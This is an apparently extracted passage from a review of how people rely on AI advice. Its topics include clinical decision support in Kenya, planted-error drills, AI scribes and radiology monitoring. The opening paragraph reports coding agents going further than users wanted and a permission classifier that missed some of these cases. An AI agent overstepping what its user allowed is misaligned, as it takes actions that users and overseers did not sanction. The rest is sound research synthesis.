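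Earlier figures partly fill that gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated systems missed some overreach when the user's instructions were ambiguous.

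Anthropic's data from real use favour auto mode, but they are harder to interpret than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also exclude sessions the system did not flag.

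The commercial interest therefore matters most when judging claims about the classifier's quality. The finding about people is more secure, at least for brief requests that interrupt other work, but it shouldn't be extended to the review of finished code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers don't yet know much about whether careful code reviewers are just as careful when an agent asks for permission to act.

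### How many planted errors are enough

Anthropic tested each person once, which is enough to estimate how often a large group accepts planted errors but gives almost no information about any one person. Even 20 tests per person give only a rough estimate. If a doctor accepts 6 of 20 planted errors, her observed rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If her true rate were 12%, she would accept six or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 54%, she would accept six or fewer about as rarely.

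| Planted errors | Accepted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

Comparing two doctors is no easier. If one accepts 6 of 20 planted errors and the other accepts 2 of 20, the threefold difference is only weak evidence that the first is less careful. Two equally careful doctors who accept eight errors between them will split them at least this unevenly about 24% of the time.

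The airport data show how many tests it takes to tell people apart. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. Averaged over the four years, Buser and colleagues needed 125 fictional threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, predicts what happens when a test becomes k times as long:

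New reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Cutting the test from 125 images to 20 gives k = 0.16 and lowers reliability from 0.7 to about 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the variation in screeners' scores would then be due to chance. If doctors differ from one another more than screeners do, fewer planted errors would be enough, but nobody has measured this. At Hunter's rate of one planted error per thousand drafts, a doctor sending 40 emails a day would take more than two years to encounter even 20.

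A department can estimate how often its doctors as a group miss errors much sooner. Fifty such doctors would encounter about 100 planted errors between them in ten weeks. If they accepted 30, the department would know that its doctors were missing between a fifth and two fifths of such errors. The range would be a little wider if some doctors encountered more than their share of the planted errors.

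### Consent, safety and trust

Staff can agree to drills in advance without knowing when they will happen. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the software was monitoring them. Knowing this may make people more careful than usual, but secret testing would be harder to justify and would probably not stay secret for long. Unlike staff, patients whose emails are used in a drill have not agreed to it, and they may wait longer for a reply, so the hospital should at least tell patients that it runs such tests.

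Even if the software blocks the "send" button, a doctor might read a wrong dose in a draft, close the draft and tell the patient the dose by phone. The software should therefore reveal the mistake as soon as she leaves the draft, whatever she has done with it.

The remaining risk can be small compared with the risk from ordinary mistakes. Suppose doctors handle a million drafts, of which 1,000 contain planted errors and 20,000 contain real ones, and accept 30% of each. If the safeguard fails in 1% of the 300 accepted drills, three planted errors will reach patients, along with 6,000 real ones. If planted and real errors do equal harm, the drills need to prevent only three of those 6,000 to offset the harm they cause. No one has yet shown that drills prevent enough real errors to do so.

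Drills can also lead people to overlook real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fictional images may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that no fictional image is present. Similarly, a doctor who reports an odd sentence could dismiss a real mistake after learning that nobody planted it.

Planting too many errors may put people off a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI system for making diagrams and introduced errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People who saw more errors used it less. Using a bad tool less is sensible, but planted errors make a good tool look worse than it is. Telling users afterwards which mistakes were planted should reduce this effect. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill, both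 for this reason and because staff who dislike the drills may switch to outside AI tools that don't have them.

Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the tool makes. To illustrate how a model can produce false output on request, Hunter and colleagues got one to generate the claim that people have three hearts. A doctor who rejects that claim has shown very little about whether they would catch a realistic error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, used subtler errors of the kind an AI might make by misreading the task, overgeneralising or reasoning incompletely. A hospital could also reuse mistakes that reviewers had found in earlier drafts, but these would leave out the kinds that reviewers tend to miss. It would need to replace the planted errors regularly, as airports do with fictional threats,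 before staff learned to recognise them.

Drills are hardest to defend when they are used to punish individuals. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and GAO reports that American screeners who fall below a monthly target must take remedial training. But screeners see hundreds of fictional threats a year, whereas an office worker might see a handful. If a hospital disciplined any doctor who accepted three or more of 20 planted errors, a doctor who accepts only 10% of errors in the long run would still have a 32% chance of being disciplined. Doctors would also have a good reason to warn each other about the drills.

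A private warning after a single failure is easier to justify, since it does little harm if the failure was bad luck. Beyond such warnings, the results are better used to find faults in how the work is set up. For example, if half of a department's doctors miss the same wrong dose, the software could show the patient's weight and the usual dose range beside every prescription.

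## Measuring and correcting reliance in live clinical care

To study how staff use AI advice without planting errors in it, clinics can ask independent doctors to review a sample of real cases, a method known as adjudication. The reviewers judge whether the advice was right and whether the clinician followed it, so each case has one of four outcomes: good advice followed, good advice ignored, bad advice followed or bad advice rejected.

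An override rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a language model checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors review 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. Clinicians had not followed 232 of them, an override rate of 23%. The panel judged that 206 of those 232 alerts gave safe and appropriate advice and only 17 gave unsafe advice, so most of the overrides were under-reliance rather than healthy caution.

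### Reviewing the first version of AI Consult

Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic record that sent the current visit's notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model for comment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs up.

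Expert reviewers were more critical. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) asked trained Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). One clinician followed bad advice and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately, while another rejected an unsafe recommendation and made the correct diagnosis and referral. Clinicians also varied in how they responded to good advice. One who saw a young woman with a runny nose added anaemia to the diagnosis after the AI pointed to her blood results. But in 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful advice.

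Results like these depend on who does the reviewing. Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, though one case had too little information to assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups probably applied different standards, although they also reviewed different samples. In the larger review, one doctor contributed 10 of the 37 cases classed as major safety concerns.

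Of the 115 harmful recommendations, clinicians appeared to adopt 25 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on 48. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The comparison is misleading because the percentages measure different things. Harmful advice counted as adopted if any of it appeared in the final record, while beneficial advice counted only if it reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan. That happened in 118 visits, although clinicians changed something in response to the AI in 552.

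The 58% may also include mistakes that clinicians would have made anyway. When the researchers reviewed the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, even though the AI had failed to catch the error rather than caused it.

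### Changes to the alerts

Penda's bigger worry was that clinicians ignored good advice or never asked for it. In January 2025 it introduced a second version, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), that runs in the background of every visit. Each time a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means it found a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert means it found a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the alert before continuing but can leave the plan unchanged.

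Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which a yellow alert helped. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

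Penda revised the design repeatedly during testing and the first month of use. It collected feedback through surveys and online discussions, and observed clinicians at work in every clinic.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, after the clinician had explained the plan | The check runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field |
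| Only serious problems produced a message | Penda added the yellow bell |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Penda added the green tick |
| Acknowledging one red alert set off another check of an unfinished note, which could produce another red alert | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
| Red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history | Penda set a more lenient threshold by changing the instructions and examples given to the model |
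| Responses became slow when many clinicians used the tool at the same time | Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds |

Some alerts were wrong for the setting. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool flagged a child's record for having no blood pressure reading, although Penda does not routinely take one. Clinicians who keep seeing alerts like this have good reason to stop reading them, and may then miss a serious one. Removing the unsuitable alerts can reduce under-reliance without pressuring clinicians to agree with the AI.

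Penda kept some thresholds strict. Missing vital signs still produced a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

### Coaching and monitoring

Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Penda could therefore tell whether a fall in alerts came from the clinicians or from a change in the software, because a more lenient threshold would reduce alerts in both groups.

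Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check of at least one part of the record was still red. In the first month it was about 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. But a high rate could mean that clinicians had not seen the alerts, had not read them or had deliberately rejected them, and each problem needs a different response.

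From March 2025 Penda worked to raise uptake. Respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly coaching, and training sessions used real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had already collected the medicine, so coaches taught them to write during the visit, while the advice could still affect the treatment. Penda's clinical leaders could see the notes, the alerts and the final record for more than 8,000 checks a day. Penda also told each clinician in the AI group their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their colleagues' rates, and the result surprised many of them.

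The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the rate in the other group stayed at about 40%. Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share in the other group stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool. The clinicians may have been taking better histories and choosing better treatments, or may have learned to write down what the AI looked for.

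A low left-in-red rate is a risky target for individual clinicians because it encourages them to clear red alerts even when the AI is wrong. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have resolved every alert sensibly, but some may have followed incorrect ones. A clinic could reduce this risk by having reviewers check samples of both the alerts that each group of clinicians resolved and those they left in red.

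Coaching did not work for everyone. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved early on but partly slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspected that these clinicians had generally lost interest.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits in the AI group with 18,990 in the group without AI. These add up to 39,579, although the paper gives the total as 39,849. Without knowing which group each visit came from, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, judged the written records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. In the seven weeks after the first month, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

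These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Reviewers still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI, though their standards were demanding, since they assessed follow-up plans and advice to the patient as well as medicines.

In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors had been only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues credited much of the later improvement to coaching. But by then Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, and clinicians had had a month to get used to it. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who had AI.

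The reviewers often disagreed. Two doctors assessed about a quarter of the sampled visits, and their chance-adjusted agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Random disagreement shouldn't favour either group, because the reviewers did not know which clinicians had AI, but it makes a single review poor evidence about an individual clinician.

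AI reviewers could assess every visit at much lower cost than doctors. On the patient's history, two OpenAI models agreed with the doctors at least as well as the doctors agreed with each other. The models also found larger benefits from AI Consult than the doctors did. GPT-4.1, for example, found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Korom and colleagues warned that these larger benefits could be misleading, because clinicians had been editing their notes in response to another language model. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who reviewed the visits.

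The clinicians' extra care took time. They spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with AI and 13.0 without. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better eight days later did not differ significantly (3.8% with AI and 4.3% without).

Patients' reports can be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients probably expected an antibiotic and went elsewhere when they did not get one.

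Two deaths during the study show why investigators need to know whether a clinician saw an alert. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The software had produced several red alerts, which the clinician could not see, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the first month after the tool had recommended oxygen. At that time, red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician ignored the advice or never saw it. Reviewers of the study's 12 safety reports found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm.

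### The randomised trial

On 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended, researchers began a trial in Penda's 16 clinics to measure patients' outcomes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time the officers got no extra incentives to follow the alerts. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

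Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 585 patients to the group without AI and 90 to the AI group. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

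The trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large benefit. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool might prevent only a few failures per thousand visits. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the group without AI had probably learned from the earlier version of the tool, which would make the groups more alike.

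The panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But the use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve.

### How often clinicians followed unsafe advice

For the 1,000 red alerts, the panel judged the quality of the advice, how far the clinician had followed it and whether that response was justified. Agweyu and colleagues published a flow diagram showing the number of alerts for each combination of advice and response.

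| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians followed 9 of the 42 unsafe recommendations fully (21%) and 16 partly (38%), and rejected 17 (40%). They therefore followed 60% at least partly, close to the 58% in the review of the first version. With only 42 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 44% to 73%. Partly following bad advice isn't always a mistake, because a clinician may have taken a sensible suggestion from it and left out the dangerous one.

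Clinicians had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the unsafe recommendations but only 22% of the 918 that were mostly or definitely safe, and they followed the other 78% at least partly. The opposite was reported for the first version, in which clinicians seemed more likely to adopt harmful advice than beneficial advice. How the reviewers counted partial acceptance probably explains much of the difference.

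The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At least 634 of these were failures to follow safe advice in full, so under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. In many of the 634, the clinician accepted part of the advice, which is harder to judge than an outright refusal. If advice is only "mostly" appropriate, a clinician might reasonably leave some of it out. A clinician may also have known something that wasn't in the record, such as that the patient couldn't afford a test. Reviewers could ask clinicians about a sample of refusals before judging them unjustified.

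Under-reliance was more common, but it may not have done more harm. Ignoring advice to complete a patient's history may have no consequences, while following one unsafe recommendation could be fatal. To compare the harm from under-reliance and over-reliance, the panel would have to estimate the harm from each response as well as count the responses.

Reviewing only red alerts also misses problems that the AI failed to flag. In the 2025 study, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the AI's final treatment check was green, compared with 68% where it was red. These figures include clinicians who never saw the colours, so they show how often a green result was wrong, not how often it misled clinicians. To find the problems that the AI missed, reviewers need to sample visits that produced no alert.

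### Errors left in AI-drafted notes and messages

The review of Penda's first version also roughly indicates how often bad AI advice ends up in a medical record. Of the 1,469 final records, 67 (4.6%) contained at least part of a harmful recommendation. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

Studies of AI scribes more often measure the errors in drafts than whether physicians catch them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They assessed 356 of the notes for omissions, wrongly included material, hallucinations and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. These assessments show what could go wrong, but a reviewer would also need the signed notes to know which errors the physicians missed.

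In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians checked a random selection of their own notes and reported infrequent hallucinations and omissions. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submitting it. Like the surveys of GPs, self-checks miss errors the doctor doesn't notice. A second clinician would need a recording or transcript of the consultation to find them.

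Some errors are easy to catch because they are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch AI scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The cardiologists also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described earlier cancer treatment. That advice would look normal in a medical letter, so another doctor could easily sign it.

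Doctors seem cautious about AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in live pilots used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Access to drafts increased the time physicians spent reading and made their replies longer, but did not save writing time. In the examples given, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

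Many of these studies measured the length of the reply and how much the clinician changed it, which doesn't show how many errors reached patients.

### Comparing AI output with radiologists' reports

Radiology departments already have a written opinion on every scan, which they can compare with the AI's result. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that this was a fairly common way to evaluate a tool because it was relatively simple. But ten interviewees were not monitoring AI at all, largely because their projects were still at an early stage. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has deployed 17 of its own imaging algorithms. They note that few hospitals have published their practical experience.

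In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports across many hospitals. A language model extracts the finding from each report, and the registry calculates how often that finding matches the AI's result. According to ACR, the registry covers tools including those that look for bleeding in the skull and blood clots in the lungs, and participating sites can compare their agreement rates with national benchmarks and similar facilities.

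According to ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, staff at a hospital see that hospital's results, managers of a hospital group see results for all its hospitals, and a national dashboard shows anonymised totals. ACR says hospitals can investigate the disagreements locally and use what they learn to choose products and manage risk.

This method can miss errors because the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. Radiologists accept 30 of the wrong results, reject the other 20, and also reject 10 correct ones. The AI and the reports then agree on 97% of scans. If the hospital reviews all 30 disagreements, it will find the 20 errors that radiologists caught and the 10 correct results they dismissed, but none of the 30 errors they accepted.

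If the radiologists become careless and accept 45 of the wrong results, agreement rises to 98.5%. The tool then seems to have improved, and there are fewer disagreements to investigate.

Tracking agreement over time can still give a warning. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated this at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected an AI tool's findings on 180 old chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers took the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but the readers may instead have learned what the tool was good at. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it did not check whether the accepted findings were correct. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software.

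Monitoring also depends on keeping the data long enough to investigate a problem. The software in that study deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the researchers retrieved the data from one of the two trusts too late. They could therefore report on changes in the images and the AI's output only at the other trust.

Hospitals can look for accepted errors by having a second radiologist reread some of the scans on which the AI and the report agreed, without seeing the AI's result or the report. In the example with 97% agreement, 30 of the 970 agreed results were wrong, so rereading 100 of those 970 scans would uncover about three errors if the second radiologist caught them all.

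## Changing how and when advice is shown

If a review shows that staff accept wrong advice or ignore good advice, an organisation can change how and when the advice is shown. The software can wait for the user's own answer before showing its advice, add explanations or sources, or mark doubtful cases. Most of these changes make people less willing to follow the AI, which prevents some mistakes when the AI is wrong but often causes others when it is right.

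### Asking for the user's answer first

Software can ask users for their own answer before showing them the AI's. A doctor who has written down her own diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, in which the software makes users think before they can accept advice. The idea was used in medicine before AI, for example by having doctors rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

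In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The three kinds of cognitive forcing required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. With ordinary advice, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

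| Right ingredient identified | No AI | Ordinary advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but they still got far fewer of these questions right than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that cognitive forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. On those questions, a rough calculation from the published averages gives an accuracy of 67% with cognitive forcing and 72% with ordinary advice. The three kinds of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking.

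Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters when physicians consult an AI, in a trial with 70 physicians. 27 used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case, while 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google before consulting it. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. That difference could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to a real decision, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

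The trial was a poor test of the main benefit of answering first, though its result seems to count against the method. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so physicians who relied on it usually gained. Physicians who answered first also received different advice, because the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses they had entered. In 10% of their cases, it also failed to show the promised comparison of the two analyses. A fairer test would have the AI analyse the case before it sees the physician's answer, then show the result only after the physician has committed to an answer.

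Columbia University reports that people in the skin-condition study deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians also deferred more, especially when a language model's explanation came first. Deferring more raises accuracy if the AI's answers are usually better than the user's own, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and lowers it if they are usually worse.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice suits a diagnosis, a dose or a grade, which takes a few seconds to enter. It makes little sense for a whole document, since a doctor who had to write her own notes would not need an AI scribe. She could still enter the diagnosis and dose before the draft appears, and the software could alert her if the draft differed from what she entered.

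### Delaying or withholding advice

A delay before the advice appears gives users time to form their own view. Waiting thirty seconds is reasonable on a difficult case, but over 40 discharge letters a day it would take up 20 minutes of a doctor's time. She might also spend the wait on another task, which would remove the benefit.

Showing advice only on request avoids the wait, but people who are confident and wrong may never ask for it. The first version of AI Consult in Kenya worked this way, and after eight months clinicians were still using it in fewer than half of visits.

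Software can also present the reasoning and withhold the conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad answers were about equally common. In one version, the advice gave the argument for an answer to the logic question without naming the answer, or the calculation for the jar without the final step.

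People who had to work out the conclusion were better at keeping their own answers when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer. On the jar task, they were also more likely to ignore good advice altogether, perhaps because some did not bother to do the sum.

Asking people questions about the AI's work can also slow them down. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One prompt asked people to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another asked what would happen if a key step changed. People who considered the assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those who considered a changed step, but not significantly less often than people who had no prompt. Using both prompts did not help either. Participants nevertheless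 rated the question about a changed step as more helpful.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper suggests the opposite, that the assumptions prompt more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no prompt. However, this analysis also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If they did, the assumptions prompt was better than no prompt. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence about either prompt.

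### Explanations

An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes a wrong answer much easier to spot. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a correct answer. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and the route ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

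In a study where people solved mazes with suggestions from an AI, those who saw its path highlighted accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. The highlighted path made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which were easier to solve unaided. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to check, and a highlighted path is easier to follow than a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for correct answers, so some of their over-reliance was a choice about how much effort to spend.

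These explanations were unusually helpful because every error was visible. When a language model is wrong, its explanation usually supports the wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers. The researchers prepared an answer to each question using ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity, and presented it as the output of a fictional AI system. They varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

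| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

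Explanations did help people notice errors when the explanation contradicted the answer. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations were contradictory, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users, but users will have fewer such clues if newer models contradict themselves less often.

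### Sources

A source lets the user check an answer against something other than the model's output. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This is better than a general loss of trust, which would have lowered both.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened links on every question that had them. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from the minority who opened links. For everyone else, the links may have served as a sign of quality. When the AI was wrong, people's average confidence in their final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without. Omitting links can also cause under-reliance, since 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

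The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. A source that doesn't support the answer would protect readers less, and it wouldn't protect those who never open it. A link to a 40-page guideline also leaves the reader most of the work of checking. Explanations were useful in the maze experiments because they made checking easier, and linking to the exact sentence would do the same.

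### Expressed uncertainty and general disclaimers

Showing users an AI system's confidence can help them focus their effort on the low-confidence answers. In the meal experiment, however, people who saw the AI's confidence did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

Bo and colleagues highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability. On the logic questions, people resisted wrong advice more often, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often, though that change could be due to chance. Part of the difficulty is that a word can be improbable even when the claim it belongs to is not in doubt. A model may give "begin" a low probability only because "start" would fit equally well, and then give a high probability to the wrong dose.

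A disclaimer is simpler. Bo and colleagues added the same reminder to check the information to every answer in another version. On the logic questions, it was the only change that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. It brought no such improvement on the jars. The researchers measured the balance with a ratio, using only cases in which the user and the AI first disagreed:

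Appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice accepted ÷ share of bad advice accepted

A ratio of 1 means that people accept good and bad advice equally often. But a user with a high ratio may still reject too much good advice. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 80 of them. A user who accepts 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad has a ratio of 2 and gets 76 questions right. A more suspicious user who accepts 30% of the good advice and 10% of the bad has a ratio of 3 but gets only 42 right.

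Bo and colleagues also doubt that the effect of a constant disclaimer would last, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice in a session of about ten minutes.

### Warnings on doubtful cases

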